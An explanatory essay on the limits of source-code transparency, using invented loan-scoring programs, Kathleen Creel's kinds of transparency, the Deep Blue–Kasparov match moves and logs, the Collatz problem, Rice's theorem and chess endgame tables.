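# Why published source code may not explain a complex system's decisions

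## What source code shows and what it leaves out

Source code is a computer program's instructions in the form in which people write and read them. Banks use programs to decide on loans, some American courts consult them before sentencing, and social media companies use them to choose what each user sees. People who object to such decisions often ask the operator to publish the code. Publication lets anyone with the necessary skill read every instruction, but whether it also explains why the program made a particular decision depends heavily on the program.

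An explanation of a decision is an account of why the system gave this output rather than another, short enough for its intended reader to follow and check. A printout of a billion correct multiplications is not an explanation, because nobody can follow it. Neither is a reassuring sentence from a bank if nobody can check it. A system is opaque to anyone who cannot explain its decisions, so it may be opaque to a customer and clear to the engineer who built it.

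### One loan, two programs

Take an invented case. A woman asks a bank for a loan. She earns 2,400 euros a month, has missed one payment in the past year, has lived at her address for a year, and sends her application at one in the morning. The bank's program has three lines:

```
if monthly income is below 2,500, refuse
if missed payments in the past year exceed two, refuse
otherwise, approve
```

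The bank refuses the applicant a loan because her income is below the limit on the first line of the code. Anyone who reads the code can tell her this, and she can also work out that another 100 euros a month would have got her the loan. That second statement is a counterfactual explanation, meaning one that names a change in the input that would have changed the decision.

Even here, the code does not contain her income. A run is one execution of a program on a particular input, and its trace is the full record of the steps in that run. Her trace is short: 2,400 is less than 2,500, so refuse. A bank that does not want to store every step can keep a log, which is a selected part of the trace, perhaps only the date and the word "refused". If a clerk types 260 for a man who earns 2,600, the program will refuse him even though its public code has no errors. Finding the mistake requires a record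 of the run that includes the income figure.

Now suppose that she tries a second bank, whose program also has three lines:

```
multiply each fact about the applicant by its weight
add up the results
if the total is at least 1.5, approve; otherwise, refuse
```

Weights are numbers that a learning system sets during training and that determine its outputs. Training data are the examples from which it sets them, in this case records of several thousand past borrowers and whether each repaid. A training program repeatedly adjusts the weights until the totals separate borrowers who repaid from those who did not about as well as they can. The finished weights are stored in a separate file from the source code.

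| Fact | Her value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly income, in thousands | 2.4 | 0.8 | 1.92 |
| Missed payments | 1 | −0.5 | −0.50 |
| Years at her address | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| Sent at night (1 for yes, 0 for no) | 1 | −0.4 | −0.40 |
| Total | | | 1.32 |

The total is below 1.5, so this bank refuses her as well. If the bank has published nothing but its code, she can learn only that it multiplies and adds. A third bank could use the same code with a weight of −0.1 for night-time applications, which would bring her total to 1.62 and get her the loan. Two lenders with identical code can therefore reach opposite decisions about the same person, and reading the code will not explain the difference.

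The table helps her much more. It shows that she fell short by 0.18, and that the same application sent after breakfast would have scored 1.72. But it doesn't explain why the hour counts against her, which she will probably want to know. The number came from the training data, not from a programmer's decision, and night-time applicants in that data presumably repaid less often. Maybe many of them were shift workers with irregular pay, or maybe a burst of fraud one winter distorted the records. To find out, somebody would have to examine the data and possibly the history behind it.

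### Three questions in one "why"

When an applicant asks the bank why it refused her, she may be asking what rule it applied, what happened in her case, or why the rule gives this result.

With the hand-written program, the code shows the rule, and the code and her income together explain the decision in her case. The first line of the code also shows why the rule gives this result. The bank's reason for choosing 2,500 rather than 2,300 is a matter of policy and would be in a memo, if it was recorded at all. With the learned program, the rule consists of the code and the weights. Explaining her case requires the facts that the bank fed in and the products in the table. Explaining why the rule gives this result requires the training data and some analysis of them.

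A system with four weights is an easy example. In a larger system, each answer may exist but be too long for anyone to use, as with the chess computer Deep Blue, which examined an enormous number of positions before every move.

### Knowing the algorithm, the code and the run

In *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that people often conflate when they ask for transparency. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns an input into an output. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code implements that algorithm, which requires understanding how the lines work together to produce the result as well as being able to read them. Run transparency is knowledge of the program as it ran on one occasion, including the hardware and the data. Creel's central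 claim is that having one kind of transparency does not guarantee having either of the others.

Functional transparency can fail even in a program that people wrote themselves, such as a climate model. Modellers join sub-models of clouds, oceans, ice and vegetation, and where these do not fit together they add kludges, local patches that make the whole model work but lack a principled justification. After enough patches, the program may not carry out quite the same algorithm that the modellers describe.

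Creel points out that checking a long program step by step could take more than a human lifetime, and that a person who finished would still not know how the steps interact or how much each contributed. This is a problem for the common view that hand-written programs are transparent. *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency* (Walmsley, 2020) calls them transparent by design because people wrote the rules, so people can in principle inspect the rules and derive the output. That is plainly right for the three-line loan program, but it may be impossible in practice for a long one.

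Her example of a structural problem comes from cosmology. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey calculated the same model with two standard software packages, CLASS and CAMB. Comparing the results exposed coding errors that cosmologists had not known about, even though anyone could have read the code of either package.

Run transparency covers what reading the code cannot reveal. Cosmic rays can flip bits stored aboard a balloon-borne telescope, and the program will then give wrong results even though every line is correct. Software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend is a more consequential case. If it counts prior arrests, and the police arrest members of one racial group more often for the same conduct, its scores will reflect that disparity. Creel argues that neither the algorithm nor the code would reveal the problem. Finding it requires knowing how the data were collected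 and how the software uses them.

Systems that learn raise a further difficulty because they involve two algorithms, one that does the learning and one that results from it. A company that publishes its training code has disclosed the learning algorithm, which a reader may understand perfectly while knowing nothing about the decision procedure it produced. The second bank's program is nearly a perceptron, an artificial neuron from 1958 that adds up weighted inputs and compares the total with a threshold. Engineers build neural networks from layers of more elaborate versions of this unit. Given the weights and a picture, one could trace the response of every unit in a smaller network and so predict how the network will classify the picture. Creel writes that it would still be unclear why the network got the picture right and how much each neuron contributed.

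Google researchers used a neural network trained to classify images to generate pictures of dumbbells, and the pictures came out with forearms and biceps attached. They guessed that the training pictures may never have included a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Reading the classifier's source code would not reveal that it associated dumbbells with arms.

More detail does not always help people, either. Doctors distrust diagnostic programs that give no reasons, but a full trace of thousands of small calculations would not reassure them. A method called LIME fits a much simpler model to the program's behaviour on cases similar to one patient's. It produces a short list of reasons that a doctor can use, such as sneezing, headache and no fatigue for a diagnosis of flu. Such an explanation can be easy to follow because it leaves out details an engineer would want to check. It does not show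 how the original program reached the diagnosis, and Creel warns that the simpler model would be of little use for finding faults in the original.

### What publishing code can remove

Creel sets aside two obstacles that matter a great deal in public life: operators who conceal their systems, and readers who lack the training to understand them. Both belong to Jenna Burrell's earlier classification of the sources of opacity (2016), which John Danaher goes through in a blog post, *What's happening inside the black box?* (2016). Some opacity comes from secrecy, because the operator wants to protect a trade secret or stop people from gaming the system. Some comes from lack of technical skill, because most people cannot read code. Some comes from complexity, by which Burrell mainly means a mismatch between machine learning, which may weigh thousands of properties of the data at once, and the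 way people reason.

*The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) suggests that laws could counter secrecy by pushing decision-makers towards open-source systems, though it concedes that companies and governments have clear interests in keeping their systems closed. But publishing source code reveals only the code. The second bank could post its three lines online and keep the weights, the training data and the applicant's log secret.

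A customer who cannot read code gains nothing from having it, but once it is published, a journalist or an expert witness can read it on her behalf. Chesterman (2020), in *Through A Glass, Darkly*, applies a similar division to the courts: a judge can order a company to produce proprietary information and can call experts to interpret a complicated system, but neither step works on systems that Chesterman calls naturally opaque, including some that use deep learning.

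Publishing a system's source code may let more people study it, which has some value, but it does not make the system any less complex. According to *Machine Decisions and Human Consequences* (2018), even experts may be unable to predict an algorithm's behaviour just by examining its code.

Cofone and Strandburg (2026), however, argue in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* that the people who deploy a system also choose how inscrutable it will be. They add that choosing a more explainable model often sacrifices little performance, and that even the operator of an inscrutable model can usefully disclose its objectives and training data. They would therefore not take claims of technical opacity at face value, because such claims can serve as an excuse. This seems right for the invented bank, which did not have to use the time of day as an input. How far the argument applies elsewhere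 depends on how much performance a simpler model would lose, which they acknowledge varies.

### Opening the box

Frank Pasquale's *The Black Box Society* (2015) is the best-known attack on this kind of secrecy. It describes technology and finance firms that hide their methods for profit, and compares the public to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see shadows on the wall but never the people who cast them. Pasquale wanted more than the natural remedy of opening the black box, and wrote that transparency is "not just an end in itself". *The Human Condition and The Black Box Society*, a review in the journal boundary 2, gave him credit for this but still found traces in the book of the old faith in transparency, which overlooks how little time and attention people have.

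Others objected that there was nothing intelligible to see. The reviewer David Auerbach wrote that even insiders cannot control the effects of their algorithms, and asked who has the time to validate hundreds of millions of classifications. Pasquale replied early in 2016 that firms deserve suspicion if they find their own products too mysterious to regulate. Even if a credit score is beyond human understanding, a regulator can find out which data went into it and forbid the use of health records. A government can withhold licences from a bank that cannot give customers a narrative account of its loan decisions. The law can also act when the results fall more heavily on some groups than on others.

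Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford make the objection more generally in "Seeing Without Knowing" (2018), arguing that seeing inside a system is not enough to understand it. They disagree with Pasquale less than it seems, since none of his three measures depends on anyone understanding the code. The remaining dispute is over whether, as some firms would like to conclude, there is no point in disclosing code that does not explain the decision.

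Source code can be worth examining even when it explains little about a system's decisions. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (2020) says that in many situations source code adds little to an explanation, and quotes "Accountable Algorithms", by Joshua Kroll and co-authors, on how ill-suited machine learning is to source code analysis. But it also says that authorities investigating an accident will still require the code, along with everything else that might reveal the cause. Busuioc, Curtin and Almada complain that scholars and regulators now talk so much about explaining outputs that they have changed what transparency means. The complaint has force because the operator usually provides the explanation, and outsiders who have nothing else must take the operator's word for it.

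Disclosing source code can be useful, and sometimes necessary, without explaining a system's decisions. If the second bank published its three lines of code, an outside examiner who confirmed that the bank runs them could establish that every applicant faces the same threshold of 1.5 and that no line adds points for the manager's friends. But the woman who applied at one in the morning would still not know why the hour counted against her.

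## Deep Blue's chess moves

In May 1997 IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match in New York. It was the first time a reigning champion had lost a match to a computer under tournament conditions. Deep Blue is more like the first bank in the loan example than the second, because people wrote its rules and could say what each was for. But Kasparov could not explain some of its moves, and he publicly suggested that human players might have supplied them.

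Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu built the machine and described it in "Deep Blue" (2002). The machine's basic method was old, and simple enough to work through by hand.

### Looking ahead

Every legal move in chess allows several replies, each of which allows several more. A program's search tree is the branching set of continuations it examines. The program has to stop somewhere, and there it applies an evaluation function, which scores the position without looking further ahead. Programmers usually measure the score in pawns. A score of 1 means White is better by about the value of a pawn, and a negative score means Black is better.

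The method called minimax works backwards from these scores, on the assumption that each player will choose whatever is best for that player:

```
at the depth limit, score the position with the evaluation function
if it is White's turn, take the highest score among the next positions
if it is Black's turn, take the lowest
```

Suppose that White can either make a quiet bishop move or take a pawn with the queen. Black can answer either of these with a rook move or a king move, and White then has two options. That makes eight final positions, with these invented scores:

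| White's move | Black's reply | Scores of White's two options | White's better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bishop move | Rook move | 2, 3 | 3 |
| Bishop move | King move | 4, 1 | 4 |
| Queen takes pawn | Rook move | 1, 0 | 1 |
| Queen takes pawn | King move | 6, 5 | 6 |

After the bishop move, Black can leave White with 3 or 4, so Black plays the rook move. After the capture, Black can leave White with 1 or 6, and again plays the rook move. The bishop move is therefore worth 3 to White and the capture only 1. White will never get the 6 in the bottom row against a sensible opponent. The main line is the sequence of best play for both sides (bishop move, rook move, then the option that scores 3).

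A refinement called alpha-beta pruning reaches the same answer with less work. Suppose the program goes through the table from top to bottom. It first finds that the rook reply to the bishop move limits White to 3. It then turns to the king reply, where the first option scores 4. It can stop there, because Black would prefer the rook reply to one that gives White at least 4. For the capture, the rook reply limits White to 1. That is worse than the 3 guaranteed by the bishop move, so the program can skip the king reply. It chooses the bishop move after scoring five positions instead of eight.

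The skipped positions leave gaps in the trace. The program has established that the capture is worth at most 1, but not its exact value. A spectator couldn't learn from the trace how White would have stood after the capture and the king reply, because the program never scored those positions.

### The size of the tree

A chess position in the middle of a game has about 35 legal moves. Programmers measure search depth in plies, or single moves by one player. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu reported that a three-minute search by Deep Blue reached 12.2 plies on average, or about six moves by each side. A full tree of 12 plies has about 35¹² final positions, or 3.4 × 10¹⁸.

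Pruning makes the number manageable. To prove that White can get at least a certain score, the program has to consider every move by Black but only one good answer to each. To prove that White can't get more, it has to consider every move by White but only one good answer to each. In each proof, only six of the twelve levels branch. The two proofs share one final position, so the total is 35⁶ + 35⁶ − 1, or about 3.7 × 10⁹. The same reasoning gives five for the small tree above. These figures assume perfect pruning, which no program can achieve because it would have to know the best move in each position before searching.

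IBM gave Deep Blue's speed as roughly 200 million positions a second. At that rate, searching the full tree would take more than 500 years, and searching the perfectly pruned one would take about 18 seconds. In three minutes the machine could search 36 billion positions. A person reading one position a second without sleeping would need over 1,100 years to read through the search behind a single move. The builders measured a lower average speed of 126 million positions a second in searches of more than a minute during the match, which reduces the reading time to about 720 years.

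A full trace would have been difficult even to store. Recording what stands on one square takes half a byte, so a whole board takes 32 bytes. At the measured speed, the positions from one three-minute search would fill more than 700 gigabytes, while a home computer of 1997 had a disk of a few gigabytes. Any record of the match would therefore be a log that omitted nearly all of the search.

### What the program consisted of

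Deep Blue's evaluation function had about 8,000 features. Some were as simple as a particular piece on a particular square, while others described the safety of a king or the prospects of a rook. Each feature had a value, and the score of a position was essentially the sum of these values. The designers tried to include every consideration they could find in chess books, then added features for known weaknesses of computers. IBM employed a grandmaster, Joel Benjamin, who worked full-time on the machine's chess knowledge from August 1996. The team used analysis of thousands of master games to help set the values, and people adjusted them by hand.

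A reader with Deep Blue's design documents could have looked up what any one feature meant, but could not have looked at a position on the board and said what thousands of features would add up to in another position twelve plies later, let alone in billions of them.

Much of Deep Blue's method for choosing moves was built into chips rather than written as ordinary source code. Its thirty general-purpose processors ran a C program that searched the upper levels of the tree of possible moves. They passed the positions they reached to 480 special chips, sixteen for each processor, whose circuits searched the last few levels and scored the positions. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) states that the chips provided most of the machine's computing power. Someone with only the C program would not have had the circuits that scored positions.

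Deep Blue also searched some lines more deeply than others. If a player has only one reasonable reply, such as the only way out of check, following that line further takes little computation and may reveal something important. Deep Blue therefore used selective extensions, rules that made it search forcing lines beyond the normal depth. In some positions it looked twenty or more moves ahead. A reader could learn these rules from the program, but would have to know what happened in a particular run to say how far Deep Blue had followed a given line.

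Deep Blue chose some moves with little or no searching. In the second game of the 1997 match, its first nine moves came from an opening book, a file of moves that grandmasters had selected. For about the next ten moves, it drew on a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games. It also had tables of solved endgames. During the 1996 match, a configuration error left the machine without its opening book for an entire game. Nobody could have discovered the error by reading the program, because the program had not changed.

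Running Deep Blue's program again might not have shown how it chose a move the first time. When many processors search one tree together, a result that arrives early lets the others skip branches they would otherwise have examined. Tiny differences in timing can therefore change which positions the machine searches before its time runs out and, if two moves are nearly equal, which one it plays. Parallel chess programs are prone to this, so Deep Blue, which used thirty processors and 480 chips and played against a clock, very likely was too.

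### A rook move in game 1

Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match. Deep Blue was already losing when, on its 44th move, it played a rook from d5 to d1 for no obvious reason. It resigned after Kasparov's reply.

Fifteen years later, Campbell explained the move to the statistician Nate Silver, who published the explanation in his book *The Signal and the Noise*. According to the retelling in *Computer glitch may have led to Deep Blue’s historic win*, a bug had left the program unable to select a move, so it fell back on a random one. The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov* reports that the team fixed the bug before the second game and that Kasparov had mistaken the random move for deep strategy.

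If Campbell was right, a bug that made Deep Blue pick a random move fully explains move 44, and chess reasoning played no part in the choice. Someone reading the source code could have found the instruction to pick a random move when all else failed, and a very careful reader might have found the bug. But they would have needed a record of the run to know that this instruction had produced move 44, rather than a search that found something subtle.

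The headline's larger claim, that the glitch may have won Deep Blue the match, is much weaker. Campbell said only that it might have led Kasparov to misunderstand what the machine could do, and Kasparov has denied that the move unsettled him. In *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, written soon after the match, the computer scientists Schaeffer and Plaat describe him as exuberant when he came to talk to the audience after game 1. They thought Deep Blue had played exactly as he expected. Kasparov later said it was game 2 that had left a scar.

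### A bishop move in game 2

In game 2 Deep Blue had White and slowly squeezed Kasparov's position. Around move 36 it had a chance to win two pawns by moving its queen to b6. Kasparov had prepared for the match assuming that computers grab material when they can, but Deep Blue instead exchanged a pair of pawns and then put its bishop on e4, blocking a black pawn whose advance would have given Black counterplay. Kasparov never recovered and resigned on move 45. He wrote afterwards that the machine had shown "a very human sense of danger".

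Chess players on the internet soon found that Kasparov had resigned too early. According to their analysis, he could have forced a draw from the final position by perpetual check, an endless series of checks that the other side cannot escape. His team waited to tell him until lunch the next day, after he had had a glass of wine.

Deep Blue had found a bishop move that, Kasparov said, only the world's best players could find, and had then allowed what he considered an easy draw. The two seemed inconsistent, and after game 3 he suggested that human players might have been making moves for the machine. Schaeffer and Plaat point out that Kasparov had missed the draw as well, so perhaps it was harder to find than he thought.

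Their explanation is that the relevant consequences lay at different depths. By their account, Deep Blue first preferred the queen move. As it searched deeper, that move's score fell because Kasparov would get significant compensation for the lost material, and the program switched to the bishop move, which had no such drawback. Its search reached all of this but stopped a few plies short of the perpetual check. This is a good explanation. It accounts for both the strong move and the oversight with one rejected move and one fact about depth, and it needs neither the source code nor billions of positions.

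They also write that Deep Blue spent roughly fifteen minutes on the bishop move, instead of its usual three. If so, a shorter search might have produced the queen move that Kasparov expected, and any counterfactual explanation of the decision should include the search time. Confirming that time requires the machine's own record, which outsiders didn't have then.

Kasparov asked IBM for printouts of Deep Blue's logs. He had some reason not to rely on the word of computer scientists who admired the machine or the company that owned it. IBM refused but later published the logs online. By then, according to The Conversation, it had turned down his request for a rematch and taken Deep Blue out of service.

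Detailed analysis of the logs established that Deep Blue had made several big mistakes during the match, which Kasparov failed to exploit. This doesn't fit the picture of an opponent that saw everything. On the charge of cheating, logs of this kind can show whether a disputed move was recorded as the result of a search, but they aren't proof that the record is authentic. IBM produced the logs and released them late, and no outsider could give the same machine the same position and compare the results. A copy given to a neutral arbiter on the evening of game 2 would have been much better evidence.

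None of this makes the accusation likely. Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* notes that others besides Kasparov made it, but Schaeffer and Plaat call it unsubstantiated, and their account explains the bishop move without a hidden grandmaster. IBM said that people had intervened only between games, when the rules allowed the team to modify the program. The delay in releasing the logs prolonged the suspicion, which prompt disclosure might have ended.

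### How the two games became one

Popular retellings often merge the rook move and the bishop move, which confuses the explanations of both. TIME reports that the move behind Kasparov's accusation may have been the glitch, which would make the bishop move of game 2 an accident. It also reports that Kasparov walked out of game 2, "forfeiting the match". He resigned only that game, which made the score 1–1, then drew the next three and lost the last.

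Klint Finley's Wired article quotes the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan praising a refined move "of defending while ahead", then attributes that move to the bug. But Deep Blue was losing when the bug occurred in game 1. Seirawan's description fits the bishop move, which nobody on the IBM team attributes to a bug in any of these accounts.

The rook move and the bishop move are easy to confuse because merging them makes a more dramatic story, in which Kasparov loses his nerve over a seemingly brilliant move that was actually chosen at random. This mistake does more harm than a wrong date would, because the rook move had no chess reason behind it, while the bishop move, on Schaeffer and Plaat's account, had a good one.

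Accounts of Deep Blue also differ on smaller details. Schaeffer and Plaat say it had 32 processors and 512 chips, while its builders say it had 30 and 480. Journalists sometimes write that it normally looked 12 moves ahead, but the figure refers to 12 plies, which is six moves by each player.

### Whether there was any mystery

In a 2026 article for the New York Times Magazine, the journalist Oliver Whang contrasts Deep Blue with modern neural networks. In the passage that appears in OODA Loop's *We Don’t Really Know How A.I. Works. That’s a Problem*, he classes it among "white box" systems and writes that "everyone knew what it was doing". He says there was "no mystery" about what went on inside such machines.

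Bostrom and Yudkowsky seem to take the opposite view in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They write that Deep Blue's programmers "necessarily sacrificed their ability to predict" its behaviour in specific situations. They argue that the programmers could not have told the machine which move to make in every possible position. There are far too many positions to store a good move for each, and a list compiled by people who were not world champions would not have beaten one. To beat Kasparov, the program had to work out moves that its makers would not have found. The programmers could still justifiably be confident that its moves would tend to lead to winning positions.

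The two claims are compatible, because Whang describes how the machine worked, while Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask whether anyone could predict what it would do. Similarly, a child who has learned long multiplication knows exactly how to multiply two fifty-digit numbers, but even a professor cannot give the middle digits of the answer without working it out.

Neither claim explains why the machine played a particular move, which is what Kasparov asked. Someone may know the whole method without knowing why it produced one move rather than another in a given position. A move that nobody predicted may still be easy to explain once it has been played. A player who would never have thought of sacrificing her queen can fully understand the sacrifice when she sees the checkmate two moves later. Elsewhere in their paper, Bostrom and Yudkowsky treat predictability and transparency to inspection as separate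 requirements for programs that take over social functions, which is consistent with this distinction.

Whang is right about the contrast he draws. Deep Blue's designers gave each of its features a meaning, so nobody had to run experiments to find out what a feature represented. But "everyone knew what it was doing" is too strong if that includes Deep Blue's individual moves, because the public waited fifteen years for Campbell's explanation of the rook move.

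Whang also allows that it may not matter if people cannot work out why a chess program moves its rook four squares instead of three (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2026). This is a fair point about Deep Blue's four-square rook move from d5 to d1, because nobody's medical treatment or parole depended on it.

### When a main line is enough

Chess programs can print their main line, and commentators often treat it as the program's reason for a move. That is justified in some positions but not in others.

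An explanation of a simple checkmate can leave out the other positions the program examined, possibly a billion of them, without losing anything. In one example, Black's king stands on the back rank behind its own pawns, and White moves a rook to that rank with check. Black's only legal reply is to block with a rook, which White captures with checkmate. The main line is three plies long, and a beginner can check that Black had no other reply. If Black had two or three other replies, the explanation could include a continuation showing why each one fails. It also needs no evaluation function, because the rules of chess determine that the game is over.

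Now suppose that in a quiet position the program scores a bishop move at 0.31 and a rook move at 0.29, so it plays the bishop move. Each score comes from a single position at the end of a main line. An engineer could compare those two positions and list the features on which they differ. Perhaps White's king is slightly safer in one, and a rook has a more open file in the other. The list would be short, and a strong player might find it interesting.

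The comparison depends on the claim that these are the right two positions to compare. Each side had dozens of alternatives at every step on the way to them. The alternatives fail outright in the checkmate, but in the quiet position most are only a little worse. Showing that one is a little worse takes another main line, which ends in another small difference between sums of features. Nobody can check the claim without more or less repeating the search. Alpha-beta pruning may also have stopped work on the rook move as soon as one reply held its score below 0.31. In that case the program never found the best play after the rook move, and there is no second position to compare. Another minute of searching might have put the rook move ahead.

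The bishop move of game 2 lies somewhere between the two. Anyone at club level can set up the board, take the two pawns with the queen, advance the black pawn, and see that Black's pieces have become active. The judgement that this activity outweighs two pawns is harder to check, because Deep Blue reached it by adding up features and a grandmaster reaches it from experience. Their agreement in this case is good evidence that the move was strong, but weaker evidence about why Deep Blue played it. A grandmaster can explain what is good about the move without knowing anything about the machine, and would have given the same explanation if the move had resulted from a bug.

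## Short programs whose results have no known short explanation

A program can be three lines long, learn nothing from data and have no hidden parts, and still produce results that nobody knows how to explain. So Deep Blue's size may not be the reason people had trouble explaining its moves.

```
start with a positive whole number
if it is even, halve it; if it is odd, triple it and add one
if the result is 1, stop; otherwise, repeat the second line
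```

The mathematician Lothar Collatz introduced the idea in 1937. Starting from 26, the program reaches 1 in ten steps: 13, 40, 20, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. Starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs to 9,232 on the 77th before coming down to 1.

Anyone can check the trace by hand, but it doesn't explain why 27 takes so much longer than 26. One part of the climb has a good explanation. The fifth step reaches 31, which is 32 − 1. Tripling, adding one and halving turns this into 3 × 16 − 1, or 47. The next round gives 9 × 8 − 1, or 71. Each round replaces a factor of 2 with a factor of 3, until no 2s are left at 243 − 1, or 242, which is even. So 31 has to rise five times in a row. The later stretches need new calculations, and doing them all would produce little more than the trace again.

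### Checking numbers without end

The Collatz conjecture is that every run ends, whatever the starting number. Nobody has proved it, although some partial results are easy. A number of the form 4a + 1, such as 5, 9 or 13, becomes 12a + 4, then 6a + 2, then 3a + 1, which is smaller than the original number. This algebra covers a quarter of all numbers, but it shows only that the run falls below its starting number, not that it reaches 1.

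An argument from averages also suggests that runs should come down in the long term. On average, two halvings follow each tripling, so each odd number in a run should be about three-quarters of the one before. This is persuasive, but it treats the steps as random, when the rule fixes every one of them. Terence Tao proved in 2019 that, in a precise sense, almost all runs fall a long way, though his result still allows exceptions.

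Computers testing the Collatz conjecture can stop each run once it falls below its starting number, because they have already checked every smaller number. Barina (2025), in *Improved verification limit for the convergence of the Collatz conjecture*, reported that every number up to 2⁷¹ reaches 1. By November 2026 the project's page, Barina's *Convergence verification of the Collatz problem*, gave the limit as 2075 × 2⁶⁰, or about 2.4 × 10²¹. A modern graphics processor checks about a trillion numbers in five seconds, and a single one would need about 345 years to cover that range. Angeltveit (2026), in *An improved algorithm for checking the Collatz Conjecture for all n<2^N*, describes a method that takes less than twice as long to check twice as many numbers, but no method can check them all because there are infinitely many.

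Even the finite results are slightly uncertain. *Computational verification of the 3x+1 conjecture* describes an earlier check that used 81.1 years of processor time, and concludes only that the conjecture is "probably" true up to that check's limit, presumably because a machine running for that long may make an error that nobody notices.

An algorithm by Andreas-Stephan Elsenhans can follow a single run from a number with a billion digits on a standard PC, but it is hard to say something that holds for every run.

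### Why no tool can check every program

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no tool can decide, for every program, whether it will finish. Suppose there were such a tool, called H. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program finishes when given its own text. If H outputs yes, D loops forever, and if H outputs no, D stops. Now give D its own text. D loops forever if H outputs yes and finishes if H outputs no, so H is wrong either way.

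Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in 1953 to properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its author wrote it. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no tool can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns any such tool into a solution of the halting problem. Suppose an auditor has a tool that decides whether a lending program would ever approve anybody. Someone who wants to know whether a program P finishes on an input x can write this:

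```
ignore the application
run P on x
approve the applicant
```

This lender approves everyone if P finishes and no one if it doesn't. The auditor's tool would therefore reveal whether P finishes, which Turing showed that no tool can do in every case. The same trick works for other properties, with the last line replaced by a program that has the property in question. (If a program that never finishes already has the property, one uses a program that lacks it instead.)

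Strictly, the theorem is about programs with unlimited memory. A real computer has a finite number of possible states, so in principle a tool could check them all. But each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states, so checking them all soon becomes impractical.

Symons and Horner (2014), in *Software Intensive Science*, describe a similar difficulty by counting paths, the possible routes through a program's instructions. Each two-way branch can double the number of paths, so n independent branches allow up to 2ⁿ. Symons and Horner estimate that ordinary software has about one such branch in every ten lines, which gives a 1,000-line program 2¹⁰⁰ paths, or about 10³⁰. Testing all of them at one per second would take around 10¹³ times the age of the universe. They also say that most scientific software is over 50,000 lines long.

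They put the longest typical program that anyone could test completely at about 300 lines, because it has roughly 10⁸ paths and would take five to ten years to test. But 2³⁰ is a little over 10⁹, which would take 34 years at one path a second, so by their own standard the limit is closer to 280 lines. That hardly affects their argument. It matters more that branches in real programs are often not independent, which reduces the number of paths. In the first bank's program, an applicant with a low income never reaches the line about missed payments, so its two branches allow three paths instead of four. Loops can increase the number of paths. The Collatz program has a single branch, on whether the number is odd or even, but goes through it 111 times on the way down from 27.

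### Proofs about particular programs

People can still prove things about individual programs. Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for all programs. For example, a program that starts at any whole number and subtracts 1 until it reaches 0 always finishes, because its number gets smaller at every step. This argument doesn't work for the Collatz program because its number sometimes goes up.

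A large number of paths need not prevent a proof either. A program with a hundred branches, each of which adds either 1 or 2 to a total that starts at zero, has 2¹⁰⁰ paths. Nobody could test them all, but the final total must be between 100 and 200 on every path, because each branch adds at least 1 and at most 2.

The best-known correctness proof for a substantial program concerns seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to a computer's processor and memory. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues announced a machine-checked proof that its 8,700 lines of C behave as its specification requires. The proof was about 200,000 lines long, or about 23 for each line of code. By Symons and Horner's rule of thumb, a program of that size would have about 10²⁶² paths. The proof covers all of them, provided that the compiler, the hardware and a few hundred lines of low-level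 code work as the team assumed.

Symons and Horner consider a related technique called model checking, in which an algorithm tests whether a model satisfies a set of logical formulas. They accept that it can work when a program matches a well-behaved model, but object that much software does not, and that showing a match generally takes about as long as testing every path. This is reasonable as a claim about software in general, but the seL4 team avoided the problem by designing the kernel with its proof in mind. Symons and Horner give a simpler example of such design in pacemakers, whose makers usually keep the number of paths very low because an untested one might harm the patient.

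Someone who wants to know why the kernel refused a particular request needs the specification and a record of the machine's state at that moment. The 200,000 lines of proof give them good reason to trust the specification, but they don't need to read the proof.

### Chess endings worked out backwards

In chess endings with few pieces, programs can find the correct result of every position. They do this by retrograde analysis, which starts from checkmate and works backwards. For a king and rook against a lone king, the program is short enough to describe in full:

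```
label every position in which Black is in checkmate
label positions in which White has a move to a labelled position
label positions in which every legal Black move leads to a labelled position
repeat the second and third lines until no new labels appear
```

White needs only one good move and Black must have no escape, which is the same reasoning as minimax in Deep Blue. Four positions show how the labels spread:

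| White king | White rook | Black king | To move | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b6 | c8 | a8 | Black | Checkmate | The rook attacks a8 and b8, and the white king guards a7 and b7 |
| b6 | c1 | a8 | White | Mate in 1 | Moving the rook to c8 gives the first position |
| b6 | c1 | b8 | Black | Lost | The only legal move, to a8, gives the second position |
| a6 | c1 | b8 | White | Mate in 2 | Moving the king to b6 gives the third position |

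Any position still unlabeled at the end is a draw. For this ending, a chess teacher could explain the last row in words. The white king takes away squares until the black king has to move into the corner, where the rook gives mate.

Some endings with more pieces have no known short explanation. In the 1970s Kenneth Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed a table of about four million entries for the ending of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen wins from nearly every starting position, and masters could ordinarily count on beating any human defender. At a conference in Toronto in 1977, Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence chess champion, and the Canadian champion Lawrence Day tried to win against Thompson's table. The AI researcher Donald Michie (1985), quoted in van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, reports that both failed despite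 many attempts. He writes that they wanted to know the ideas behind the defence and were told each time, "It's in the table."

The experiment was small, involving two masters at one conference. But both knew the ending and the rules completely, and had seen every move played against them from the table.

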